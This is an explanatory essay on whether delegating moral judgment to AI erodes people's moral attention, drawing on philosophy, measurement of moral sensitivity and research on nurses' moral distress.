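# Does Handing Judgment to AI Weaken People's Moral Attention?

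## What is moral attention, and how could anyone tell that it had declined?

Moral attention is the capacity to notice that something in a situation matters morally before anyone has pointed it out. A teacher uses it when they notice that a joke going round the class is hurting one child, as does an accountant who pauses over a payment that every rule permits. People who delegate to an AI system let it do part of the perceiving, weighing or deciding they would otherwise do themselves. Whether they then notice less is an open question that few researchers have tested directly. Most of the evidence comes from older work on nurses, checklists and business decisions, and from recent experiments on AI users that tend to measure something related but different.

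### Weil, Murdoch and Blum

Philosophers wrote about moral attention long before psychologists tried to measure it. Attention is the central ethical concept of Simone Weil (1909–1943), a French philosopher and political activist, according to her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She meant something close to waiting. In *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies* (1951), an essay she wrote in 1942, Weil describes pupils who, when told to pay attention, frown, hold their breath and stiffen their muscles, but two minutes later cannot say what they were attending to. She thought real attention required a person to suspend thought, keeping what she knows within reach but leaving her mind open to the thing in front of her. Weil blamed bad translations and absurd answers in geometry on thought having "seized upon some idea too hastily". She saw love of one's neighbour as the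 same openness towards someone who suffers. Her example is the legend of the Grail, in which the vessel belongs to the first comer who asks its wounded guardian, "What are you going through?" To ask that sincerely, the visitor has to see the guardian as a particular man rather than as an example of the unfortunate.

The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) borrowed the word "attention" from Weil, dropped its religious side and gave it a more active sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, she defined it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Her best-known illustration is a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, brusque and tiresomely juvenile, but doesn't show it. M later admits to herself that she is snobbish and jealous. She reconsiders D and gradually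 comes to see her as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Murdoch supposes that D has meanwhile moved away or died, so M has no occasion to treat her differently. Only M's view of D has changed, and Murdoch counts that change as moral activity. The example matters for measuring attention because M's attention improved without any change in her behaviour, and attention could presumably decay in the same way.

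Murdoch's idea of attention requires more than accurate perception. Julius King, a character in one of her novels, perceives other people's vanity very well and uses what he perceives to harm them. Noticing is less demanding, but it has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways to fail in her account: a person may not notice that a situation calls for attention, may notice but be too self-absorbed to focus, or may focus and still see the other person unjustly. A lapse of moral attention, as defined above, is the first kind of failure. It is hard to detect in oneself because, as Murdoch writes, "I can only choose within the world I can see."

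Lawrence Blum's *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) uses this point to criticize moral theories built on rules and deliberation. Blum argues that a person can apply her principles impartially and deliberate with skill, but all of it may come to nothing if she does not perceive that she is in a moral situation. Murdoch attributed this perception largely to the individual's own efforts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she neglected social influences such as stereotypes, which people absorb without choosing to and which affect whose distress they notice. Psychologists tend to agree with the objection. *An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business* traces differences between people to experience, socialization and learning, which make some schemas come to mind more readily than others. Vance and Werner, in *Attentional Moral Perception*, are more optimistic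 about the starting point and hold that people's perceptual attention already tends towards morally relevant features. On either view, habits and surroundings could plausibly change what a person notices without her deciding to care less.

### Noticing as the first of four steps

The psychologist James Rest included noticing in his four-component model of moral action, and most later measurement starts from that model. Jordan (2007) reviews this work in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*. Rest's components are moral sensitivity (being aware of how one's actions affect others and of the possible responses), moral judgment (working out which response is right), moral motivation (wanting to do it more than one wants other things) and moral character (carrying it through). Psychology and nursing researchers who measure moral attention call it "moral sensitivity". Rest and his colleagues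 warned that the components follow no set order in time. That seems right, since a nurse who decided long ago that family quarrels are none of her business may have stopped noticing them.

Noticing moral issues and judging them are also only partly related. Jordan reports that the two correlated at 0.51 among first-year dental students, but at 0.24 among juniors, which was not statistically significant. Moral judgment, the component psychologists have studied most, explains only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour.

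An invented case shows why it helps to distinguish the steps. A hospital uses an AI system to draft discharge plans. One plan is for an 84-year-old woman who is recovering from a broken hip and will go to live with her nephew. The medication, physiotherapy and follow-up appointments are all correct, but the plan leaves out that she is afraid of her nephew. She has never said so outright, but she goes quiet when he visits, and she has asked twice whether she could stay another week. The nurse on duty, who has seen and heard all this, reads the plan and approves it.

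The nurse's approval could mean several things. She may not have connected the silences and the questions with the plan, which would be a failure to notice. She may have noticed them but put them down to ordinary nerves about leaving hospital, in which case she may have judged badly. Or she may have believed the woman was frightened and thought somebody ought to ask about it, but signed anyway because the ward needed the bed and the doctor had already fixed the date. She would then have noticed and failed to act, and she might feel moral distress, which comes from knowing or believing what is right and being kept from doing it. A nurse who noticed nothing would have no reason to feel it. The patient goes to her nephew in all three cases, but more time and authority would help a nurse who felt unable to speak and not one who had noticed nothing.

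Weil would have doubted that noticing and acting can be separated so clearly. In her reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the actions that follow are "just the automatic effect" of the moment of attention. On that view, the nurse who saw the fear and signed had not paid full attention. Rest's model is more useful for research because it lets an investigator ask separately what a person noticed and what she did.

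### How researchers measure noticing

The easiest method is to ask people about themselves. On the moral attentiveness scale that the management researcher S. J. Reynolds published in 2008, reproduced in Auburn University's *Moral Attentiveness Self-Assessment*, respondents rate twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements concern how often respondents encounter moral questions ("In a typical day, I face several ethical dilemmas"), and others how much they think about them ("I like to think about ethics"). *Adaptation and validation of the spanish version of the moral attentiveness scale* found the same two-part structure among 428 respondents. The scale seems to measure something real, since Jordan notes that in Reynolds's early work moral attentiveness was associated with ethical behaviour, as reported both by the people themselves and by others.

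If the nurse's score fell in the year after her ward brought in the AI, her answers would not show whether she was noticing less or whether she faced fewer dilemmas because the software was settling matters that used to reach her.

Nursing has its own measure, the Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire. *Moral sensitivity in nursing practice* (1995) reports answers from 145 nurses in psychiatric settings and 150 in medical and surgical ones, and lists the questionnaire's main dimensions, including benevolence, the experience of moral conflict, and trust in medical knowledge and principles of care. Several of these are attitudes, and a nurse could hold all the right attitudes and still fail to notice that a patient is frightened. The questionnaire is nevertheless widely used. In *The level of moral sensitivity among nurses*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) pooled 99 studies with 29,387 nurses and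 found a mean of 4.49 on a seven-point scale, which they call moderate. Each study surveyed its nurses only once, so none can show whether any nurse's score rose or fell. Comparing old surveys with new ones would not fix this, because the averages varied with the version of the questionnaire.

A more basic limit of self-report is that people cannot report what they failed to notice. Weil wrote of the capacity to attend to someone who suffers, "Nearly all those who think they have this capacity do not possess it." That is too sweeping to take as data, but the logic holds, since the nurse who missed the old woman's fear cannot report missing it when she fills in the form.

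In a better kind of test, researchers give people a realistic case that contains a moral problem, without mentioning ethics, and record what they bring up. One study in Jordan's review showed 111 television viewers a news story about a hit-and-run accident and then interviewed them, supposedly about their opinions of TV news. The viewers followed the story reasonably well, picking up about half of its ten general characteristics, but on average they mentioned only 3.63 of the eleven ethical issues involved in reporting it.

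Whether people are told that a test is about ethics makes a large difference. Another study in the review asked 281 medical students to list all the ethical issues in a case. Second-year students listed the most, and third-years did no better than first-years, although the number of technical medical issues students spotted rose with every year of training. This is weak evidence that clinical training crowds out moral attention, because the study compared different students in each year and the instructions had already told them that there was something ethical to find. Jordan, drawing on the psychologist Darcia Narvaez, points out that announcing a test's purpose removes the step in which a person realises that the situation is a moral one. Someone who had largely stopped noticing moral issues unprompted could still do well on such a test.

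Unannounced tests depend on a judgment about what counts as a moral problem, usually taken from a panel of experts or a professional code, and Jordan observes that codes can leave out important issues. The scores are also not very reliable. Developers retested the same people on four of the tests, and only two gave adequately consistent scores, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.65.

### Lost ability or a stricter threshold

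Most of these tests count how many problems a person finds. A falling count could mean that the person has become worse at telling troubling cases from harmless ones, or more reluctant to call anything a problem. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals against noise, offers a way to separate these explanations.

Imagine giving the nurse a stack of discharge plans and asking her to write down anything she would query. Half the plans contain a moral problem and half do not. A hit is a moral query about a plan that has a problem, and a false alarm is a moral query about a plan that has none. The theory assumes that every plan arouses some degree of unease, that plans with a problem arouse more on average, and that the nurse speaks up when her unease passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe her:

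d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The first number, d′, is the distance between the average unease that the two kinds of plan arouse, and so measures her ability to tell them apart. The second, c, locates her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that she is slow to raise a concern. With invented figures:

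| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| With the AI, ability lost | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| With the AI, threshold stricter | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.66 | 0.58 |

In both of the lower rows the nurse catches 60 per cent of the problems, down from 80, so a test that counted only hits would not distinguish the two results. When false alarms stay at 0.20, d′ falls by about a third, which means she tells the two kinds of plan apart less well. The rise in c to 0.29 can mislead here, because her threshold is still 0.84 standard deviations above the average harmless plan. c is measured from the midpoint between the average harmless and troubling plans, and that midpoint has shifted because troubling plans now arouse less unease in her. When false alarms drop to 0.08, d′ hardly changes and the threshold rises from 0.84 to 1.41. This nurse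 can still tell the plans apart but speaks up less often. Encouraging her to speak up might bring the hits back, whereas with a nurse whose d′ had fallen it would mostly bring more false alarms along with them.

The method requires cases with no moral problem, and few tests include any. One exception in Jordan's review is Karcher's 1996 study of 103 accounting auditors. Each auditor read three cases, one with a severe ethical problem, one with a mild problem and one with none, and listed any problems they saw. One clean case per person is enough to estimate a false-alarm rate for a group but not for an individual. Even with ten cases of each kind, the standard error of a single nurse's d′ would be about 0.6, as large as the whole drop from 1.68 to 1.09. Researchers would have to pool results from many nurses or give each nurse a great many plans, but a nurse who reads a hundred plans that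 keep leaving out patients' troubles will soon guess what the test is about. A "false alarm" may also be a real problem that the panel of experts overlooked.

### Momentary and lasting effects

If a good test showed that nurses notice less while an AI drafts their plans, the next question would be whether they recover without it. A momentary effect would end when the nurse stopped using the AI. A lasting effect would continue afterwards, so she would miss the frightened patient even on a ward where colleagues write the plans by hand. A hospital could deal with a momentary effect by changing the software or the routine around it, but a lasting one would stay with the nurse wherever she worked and leave her less able to check the AI or manage without it.

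Business ethics already has a name for something like the momentary effect. In *Ethical Blindness*, Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage (2011) use the title phrase for a decision-maker's temporary inability to see the ethical side of a decision. They build partly on research into ethical fading, the process by which that side drops out of view. They describe people of normal or even high integrity who still hold their values but, in a particular setting, cannot access them and don't realize it. Once the setting changes, these people are often shocked at what they did. The model is theoretical, illustrated with testimony people gave after the event, and it is not about AI. But if delegation works in a similar way, people should start noticing ethical issues again when the AI is gone.

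A survey that found less noticing among heavy users of AI could not distinguish a momentary effect from a lasting one. It also could not show that the AI was responsible, since people who notice less to begin with may be more willing to delegate. Researchers would need to test the same people without the AI, then with it, then without it again. Suppose the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.20 while the hit rate fell from 0.80 to 0.60 with the AI. A return to 0.80 without it would suggest a momentary effect, while a rate that stayed at 0.60 would suggest a lasting one. Researchers would also need a comparison group, because scores can fall for reasons unrelated to the AI. In one study that Jordan reviews, a group of only six students who took no ethics course scored significantly lower on moral sensitivity the second time they were tested. If they had used an AI between the tests, it would have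 been easy to blame the AI for the decline. To show a lasting loss, the final test would have to come weeks or months after the AI was removed, because a nurse tested ten minutes after the software goes off may still be working in the habits it encouraged.

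## Why would handing over judgment weaken it?

If people still notice less after the AI has gone, something about them must have changed while they were using it. Writers on AI usually blame lack of practice. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through want of experience and practice. Applied to noticing, the argument runs:

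1. Moral attention, which philosophers in this debate often call moral perception, is a skill.
2. People acquire and keep a skill by exercising it repeatedly and finding out how they did.
3. Delegating judgment to AI takes away occasions for exercising the skill.
4. So people who delegate become worse at noticing what matters morally.

The conclusion also requires that the judgments people still make themselves are too few to maintain the skill. Someone can practice less without losing a skill, as when a pianist drops one of three weekly rehearsals.

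### Aristotle, Braverman and Vallor

Aristotle held that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. *Phronesis*, or practical wisdom, was his term for the ability to work out what is fitting in a particular case. He thought a young person could excel at geometry and still lack it, because it comes from experience of particular cases. He also advised listening to older people even when they cannot prove what they say, because experience has taught them to see what is right. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe the virtuous person in this tradition as someone who sees what to do, does it and feels good about doing it. They doubt that any set of rules could replace this ability to see what to do. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target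 but miss that he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine, details that could make a human soldier hesitate.

The word "deskilling" became familiar through studies of factory work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American Marxist and former coppersmith, argued that managers used machinery to separate the planning of work from the doing of it. A machinist who once studied a drawing and decided how to cut the metal now tended a machine that followed instructions from an office. Some sociologists disputed how general the pattern was, because automation also created skilled jobs in engineering and administration.

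Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, applied this debate to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the paper Green credits with developing the idea. Her examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. Soldiers who no longer decide when to fire get less practice in restraint, and relatives who leave an old man's care to a robot lose a chance to learn how to respond to need. Like some in the labour debate, Vallor argued that technology could also build skill, in this case moral skill, but that commercial and cultural pressures were not pushing it in that direction.

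*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on crisis-management technology, gives a more recent definition that includes loss of confidence as well as loss of skill. Lost confidence alone would raise a nurse's threshold for speaking up without reducing her ability to tell when something is wrong (her d′).

### A judge and some managers

In 2022 the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman applied Aristotle's account to machine learning. They thought something would still be wrong even if AI made fairer decisions than people do. As Yang (2026) reconstructs their reasoning in *Against Moral Deference*, exercising practical wisdom is part of living well, not merely a means to good decisions. When AI takes over hiring, lending and the allocation of resources, people lose the activity through which they become and stay good at judging.

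Eisikovits and Feldman's best-known example is a sentencing case that involved no AI. Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, had to sentence a man who had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. She gave him eleven months, well under the two-year minimum, and let him work by day and return to jail at night. He served the sentence and found a new job. The prosecution appealed, a higher court insisted on the minimum, and Forer imposed it and then resigned. Eisikovits and Feldman liken sentencing guidelines to algorithms because both replace weighing the details of each case. In *From data to meaning*, Alves and Alves (2025) extend the comparison to nurses. They argue that a nurse who no longer does the judging loses some of her moral agency and professional identity, even where an algorithm's recommendations are accurate on average.

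Forer had not lost her skill. She saw what set this man's case apart and knew what she thought was right, but a higher court stopped her from doing it. That is closer to moral distress than to deskilling. Her story supports the claim that a procedure can take away occasions for judgment. Any loss of skill would be more likely in a judge appointed later, who had never sentenced anyone without guidelines, but Eisikovits and Feldman offer no evidence about such judges.

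Dirk Lindebaum, a management professor, and three colleagues make a more specific prediction in a theoretical paper of 2026. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), they expect "epistemic de-skilling", a gradual loss of knowledge-related abilities, mostly among managers who use generative AI as a shortcut under intense time pressure. These managers may stop asking questions, seeking other views and learning from the people they deal with. The researchers expect the opposite, "epistemic up-skilling", among managers who know they will have to answer for their decisions. AI often cannot explain its answers satisfactorily, so these managers have to work out the missing reasons themselves and may judge better as a result. But they first have to notice that reasons are missing, and a busy manager may not, because a chatbot can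 produce a fluent justification for nearly anything, which is easily mistaken for an explanation.

### One skill or many?

It is unclear what kind of skill moral attention is. Noticing and judging correlated only modestly in the studies Jordan reviewed, so a person might delegate many decisions about what to do and still get plenty of practice at noticing. Ferdman, in *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, argues that AI could weaken other human capacities besides the moral one, including the epistemic, the social and the capacity to will. Yang, following Aristotle, treats feeling as part of moral perception, since people grasp that someone's suffering matters partly because it can pain them. The nurse who sees that an old woman is afraid of her nephew probably draws on all of these capacities and on some knowledge of what happens to patients after they leave, while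 an accountant who pauses over a payment needs quite different knowledge.

If moral attention is one general skill, though, a manager who lets AI shortlist job applicants still practises it every evening with her children, neighbours and ageing father. Green himself observes that most of moral life happens in everyday dealings with other people. A few hours' less practice at work would then hardly matter. If moral attention is instead a set of separate skills, each belonging to a particular setting, family life would do little for the manager's ability to notice an unfair shortlist, but any loss of skill would also be confined to work. Eisikovits and Feldman suggest that judging less at work may affect private life too. If skill carries over in that direction, practice at home ought to carry over to work.

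A narrower version of the argument avoids this difficulty. Professionals notice some things only because they know their setting well, and they can maintain that part of their skill only there. Losing it would not amount to "innovating us out of moral competence", the phrase Alves and Alves take from Eisikovits and Feldman, but it would still matter to patients, pupils and defendants, who depend on strangers to notice things.

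Defenders of the broader argument can also reply that delegation has reached private life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in real conversations, counts having the AI write personal messages or dating profiles without substantive input from the user as a sign of delegation. A man who has a chatbot write the apology to his sister doesn't have to think much about what hurt her. How much practice people lose this way is unknown, and someone who first talks the quarrel over with the chatbot might think about his sister more than he otherwise would.

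### Practice without feedback

Repetition alone doesn't make people good at something. Aristotle pointed out that playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones. Moral attention is especially hard to practise well, because people who miss something seldom find out. If a nurse approves a discharge plan that sends an old woman to live with a nephew she fears, the staff may never hear what happened to her.

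According to Alves and Alves, nurses are supposed to learn by perceiving, weighing and acting, and then reflecting with help from supervisors, journals and debriefings. On a ward without that help, ten years of writing discharge plans could as easily teach a nurse to overlook patients' fear as to recognise it. She might then lose little by handing those plans to an AI. The argument that judgment weakens without practice is more convincing for well-supervised work, and for trainees, who could lose the chance to develop the skill at all.

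A gradual loss would also be hard to notice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while together they erode the skill. The paper still considers deskilling relatively visible, because performance assessments that once showed competence begin to show decline. It also considers deskilling the easiest problem to treat, by restoring the practice. But assessments can reveal a decline only if the skill was tested before, and an employer who has never tested moral attention has no earlier score to compare.

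### How much has the user handed over?

People can use AI without delegating their judgment to it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points to decades of research in which people over-relied on automation, under-used it or rejected it after seeing it err, and concludes that researchers have to establish where people are delegating rather than assume that they are. *Who's in Charge?* offers one way to do this. One of its criteria for moderate delegation is that the user repeatedly asks what to do, typically three or more times in a single conversation, and the AI recommends specific actions instead of helping the user think the decision through. A user who asks which people a decision might hurt, and then decides for herself, would not fit that pattern, and has probably had more practice at noticing such harms.

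Mühlhoff (2026), in *From delegation to moral abdication*, classifies uses of language models by how much judgment the user delegates and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge the model draws on. He calls prompts "delegation artifacts" because they show how the work is divided between user and system. In his two case studies, automated grading in schools and contract termination in public administration, he argues that the interface and the way the institution presents the task can hide how much judgment people have handed over.

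A teacher might give an AI model a marking scheme and ask whether an essay mentions the four causes listed there. Another might upload the essay and ask what grade it deserves. The second teacher has delegated nearly all the judgment to a model whose standards she has never seen. Mühlhoff holds that users must keep control of the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation risks becoming moral abdication.

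Roberts and Coleman, in *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts*, report a real case involving contracts. An employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government cost-cutting body, wrote a script that used AI to pick out contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He told the model to select anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and it flagged a contract for internet service. The prompt is relevant in Mühlhoff's terms because it left the model to decide what supporting a patient involves.

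A user can abdicate judgment to an AI on the first day of use, before any skill has had time to fade. This matters to the practice argument because the user then has no judgments left to practise on.

Yang doubts that people will defer to machines as much as Eisikovits and Feldman, on Yang's reading, assume. Yang argues that a machine cannot be held responsible, because it lacks the awareness of its actions and their significance that Aristotle required. People therefore cannot hand moral judgment over to it, so they have a reason to stay involved. Yang is writing about hypothetical machines that would choose their own ethical standards, but the argument would apply at least as well to today's chatbots.

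A US court case involving DOGE suggests that leaving responsibility with people may not be enough to make them use their own judgment. DOGE used ChatGPT to classify research and cultural grants by whether they related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and then terminated many of them. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, the court ruled that the classifications were the government's own for constitutional purposes. Responsibility therefore stayed with people, as Yang says it must, but they had still adopted ChatGPT's classifications and rationales for "grant after grant". Lindebaum and colleagues set a stricter condition, which is that managers must know they will have to explain themselves.

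### Does delegating routine work free attention for people?

The most practical objection is that AI could take over dull work and leave people more attention for each other. Green hopes that AI might solve easier problems and let people concentrate on hunger, healthcare and peace. Alves and Alves suggest that student nurses who no longer have to search for and format information could think more about patients' preferences and circumstances.

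Wood and Rebera give the most detailed account, treating judgment as a finite resource that fatigue, overload and emotional stress use up. Their example is a military commander who can handle the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. They argue that she should not use an opaque AI system, one whose route from input to output nobody can follow, unless she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the critical decisions. They picture judgment as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. Someone who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to 0, and if she has plenty left, she delegated unnecessarily.

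This is also their answer to the deskilling worry, since a person who follows the rule uses nearly all her judgment every day. But Wood and Rebera also say that people whose judgment is depleted overlook information. A nurse who ended every shift with her reserves near 0 would be most likely to miss a frightened patient in the last hour. Nobody can measure those reserves, so she would have to estimate them using the same judgment that might be failing.

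Wood and Rebera would allow an overloaded person to delegate, but Lindebaum and colleagues expect deskilling under time pressure. Both could be right, because on an understaffed ward the alternative to the AI may be an exhausted nurse who notices very little. Delegating could then help tonight's patients while gradually making her worse at the job.

Green writes that airlines use autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight and leave take-off and landing to the pilots, who must not lose those skills. Moral judgment is harder to divide this way, because pilots know when they are going to land, while moral problems often turn up unannounced during routine work. A teacher marking thirty essays to check whether her class understood a novel may find one in which the pupil seems to be describing her own home. Wood and Rebera similarly observe that people can be stopped short by something that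 matters when they were not looking for it. If AI marks the essays, the teacher gains an evening but may never read that one. She could spend the time talking to pupils and learn more that way, or the school could give her another class.

People also learn from routine work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that in many fields people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and that these tasks are the most likely to go to AI first. The paper proposes leaving some of them to people, even though this is slightly less efficient, and giving junior staff work at the edge of their ability. Ferdman is less worried about repetitive tasks and thinks AI can take over some of them without reducing anyone's skill. The disagreement may depend on who is doing the task. The twentieth discharge plan of the week is repetition for an experienced nurse, but a student may need to read dozens before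 she can tell when something is missing.

Wood and Rebera concede that their rule fails in one situation, when a system always takes over the same task because that saves the most judgment. People may then lose the skill that task required, and Wood and Rebera know of no sure remedy. They hope that self-reflection will help people notice what they are losing, and that moral skills may grow as technical ones decline. That growth would do little to make up for the loss if the lost skill were itself a moral one, such as seeing what a discharge plan leaves out.

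### The state of the evidence

So far this debate has relied mainly on argument. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, collected 937 papers, of which 584 were empirical, and only 21 of those concerned AI. They report that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the writing on moral deskilling. The only primary study on that topic whose result they describe is a classroom quasi-experiment, which found a modest effect that they call "consistent with displacement of human interaction and reflective work".

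The review included only papers that documented or proposed harms, so the shortage of measurements doesn't suggest that it overlooked evidence of harm. It may have missed later work because the database search for its starting papers ended in August 2025. The 21 AI studies relied overwhelmingly on self-reports, which are poorly suited to detecting what people fail to notice.

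## What does moral distress show about how nurses stop noticing?

Scholars have studied moral distress in nurses for some forty years, longer than researchers have studied AI users. Nurses feel this distress when they see what is wrong with a patient's care and cannot put it right, so it is a sign that they have noticed something. Some of these scholars also believe that too much of it eventually stops nurses noticing. If they are right, moral attention can fail in people who get plenty of practice at it, which the deskilling argument would not predict.

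### Seeing what is right and being unable to do it

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing ethics. He used it for cases in which a person "knows the right thing to do" but constraints within the institution leave her almost no way of doing it. He had in mind doctors' authority over nurses, hospital policies, and shortages of staff and time. He distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which principles apply or even what the problem is, and from moral dilemmas, where clear principles support incompatible actions.

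Later writers have disagreed mainly about the constraints. Brown and Solbakk (2026), in *Moral distress*, sorted 58 papers that define the term. In 25, the constraint has to come from the institution. In another 19, it can also come from within the person, such as a lack of courage. The other 14 require no constraint, so uncertainty or a conflict of duties can be enough. Brown and Solbakk think these 14 definitions miss what is distinctive about the experience, the feeling that one must do something and can't. They also replace Jameton's "knows" with what a person "takes to be" right, because a mistaken conviction feels the same as a correct one, so a nurse can suffer moral distress even when she is wrong about what she should do.

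Almost every definition of moral distress assumes that the nurse has noticed something. *What is 'moral distress'?* (Morley, Ives and colleagues, 2017) collects 20 definitions, one of which explicitly requires the nurse to be aware of a moral problem. The paper's own definition is much broader and requires only a moral event, psychological distress and a direct causal link between them, but the nurse still has to experience the event. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient and cannot say why has noticed something. Another definition in the collection, by Barlem and Ramos, includes reduced moral sensitivity as part of moral distress. Researchers who adopted it could not ask whether distress reduces sensitivity, because they would have assumed the answer.

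Nurses feel moral distress only about things they have noticed, so a fall in distress on a ward is ambiguous. The hospital may have hired more staff or given nurses a say in decisions, so that they can now act on what they see. Alternatively, the nurses may have stopped noticing the things that used to distress them.

The usual way of scoring moral distress can give the same score to nurses who don't face a problem and nurses who have stopped minding or noticing it. In *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job*, Maunder, Heeney and colleagues (2023) gave staff at a Toronto hospital a list of 27 situations, such as witnessing poor care because a team communicates badly. Respondents rated how often each one happened and how much it distressed them, both from 0 to 4, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings and added up the results. The communication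 item scores 0 for a nurse whose team communicates well, for one who sees bad communication every day but no longer minds (4 × 0), and for one who has stopped noticing it and answers that it never happens. Publishing the two ratings separately would identify the nurse who no longer minds, but the other two would still look alike.

### From distress to numbness

Epstein and Hamric's *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* (2009) proposed an influential account of how distress wears people down. Epstein and Delgado's *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress* explains it through the case of Mr Jones, an 82-year-old nursing-home resident with dementia who kicks and punches his caregivers. Three have needed emergency treatment. The nurses are sure he should have enough medication to make his care safe, but his wife refuses sedation, and the doctors, who see him only briefly,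 downplay the problem.

The nurses' distress climbs for weeks. When Mr Jones has a stroke and goes to hospital, it drops sharply, but not to zero. The remaining distress is called moral residue, the lasting sense of having gone against one's own values while nobody listened. A similar patient later revives it ("here we go again"), so the next episode starts from a higher baseline and leaves more residue. The "crescendo effect" refers to both the rise of distress within each case and the slower rise of residue from case to case.

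When nurses reach a breaking point, some object more forcefully, for instance by calling for an ethics consultation, while others burn out or go numb. Epstein and Delgado write that numb staff "may no longer recognize or engage in" situations that call for moral sensitivity, but a nurse can recognise such a situation without engaging in it. She may see that the next Mr Jones is being mishandled and still keep out of his room. *From moral distress to resilient ethical climate among general practitioners* describes the same stage as "ethical stillness", an insensibility that protects people from hurt feelings. This could also mean either that they no longer feel distress or that they no longer notice what is wrong.

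There is little evidence for the model. Epstein and Hamric based it on interviews with nurses and doctors. Three years later, Hamric (2012) wrote in *Empirical Research on Moral Distress* that it had "yet to be directly tested", and nobody had developed a separate measure of residue. Later studies have tended to survey people once and then cite the model. *Moral distress and turnover intention in deceased donor organ procurement teams*, a Serbian survey, found a correlation of 0.52 between distress and intending to leave. It correctly describes its findings as consistent with the crescendo effect, but surveying people once cannot show that anyone's baseline has risen. If residue builds up over a career, experienced nurses should report more distress than new ones, but Epstein and Delgado found inconsistent evidence for this.

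Larger studies give some support to the crescendo and less to the numbing. *Ethical value conflicts in healthcare and their effects on nurses' health* (2024) surveyed 1,817 nurses at six Swedish hospitals. Nurses who often met ethical conflicts also tended to find them more stressful, which we wouldn't expect if frequent exposure numbed people. However, a nurse who had stopped noticing conflicts would have reported few of them, so the study would have counted that nurse as rarely exposed.

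Maunder and colleagues surveyed the Toronto staff six times between September 2020 and February 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and analysed responses from the 151 who worked with patients. They measured depersonalisation, a loss of empathy and concern for patients that comes close to numbness. The most depersonalised staff in autumn 2020 reported more distress the following spring, whereas they should have reported less if depersonalisation stopped people noticing moral problems. Distress that spring also predicted depersonalisation in early 2022, but the analysis did not adjust for how depersonalised people had been at the start, so the same people may have scored high throughout.

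Maunder and colleagues suggest that depersonalisation may be a defence, which would make sense only if staff still had something to defend against. These staff may have grown colder towards patients while still seeing what was going wrong. The questionnaire also named each problem, so it could not show whether they would have noticed it unprompted. Supporters of the crescendo model could accept either result, since they expect distress to rise before the breaking point and think it may fall afterwards. The model will be hard to disprove until someone can say when that point comes.

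A ward's distress could also fall without any individual changing. Nikolic (2026), in *Adverse Moral Selection*, argues that moral residue builds up in staff who consider themselves answerable for what happens to a patient, whether or not they caused it. In one example, a resuscitation fails because somebody never ordered a supply. The doctor in charge is distressed about the death for days, while the person who forgot the order shows no distress. People like that doctor are more likely to burn out and leave. Colleagues who feel little stay, gain seniority and set the standard for newcomers. Nikolic presents this as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by following clinicians for two or three years to see whether those with the most residue leave and whether sensitivity falls with length of service.

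### Ninety-nine surveys

The meta-analysis of 99 moral sensitivity surveys by Zhao and colleagues does not support that second prediction. Average moral sensitivity was 3.78 out of 7 among nurses with up to five years' experience, 4.51 among those with six to ten years, and 4.40 among those with ten or more. But the differences were not statistically significant, and the groups were based on years in nursing rather than years on one ward, so the results hardly refute Nikolic either.

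Scores varied most clearly with country and questionnaire. The averages were 5.22 in China, 4.82 in Korea, 4.44 in Iran and 3.28 in Turkey. Among the main versions of the questionnaire, averages ranged from 3.57 on the original to 5.46 on a shorter revision. It is hard to separate the effect of country from that of questionnaire, because 32 of the 35 Chinese studies used a Chinese version of the revised questionnaire, while the Turkish studies mostly used the original. Chinese nurses may be more sensitive than Turkish nurses, or their questionnaire may produce higher scores.

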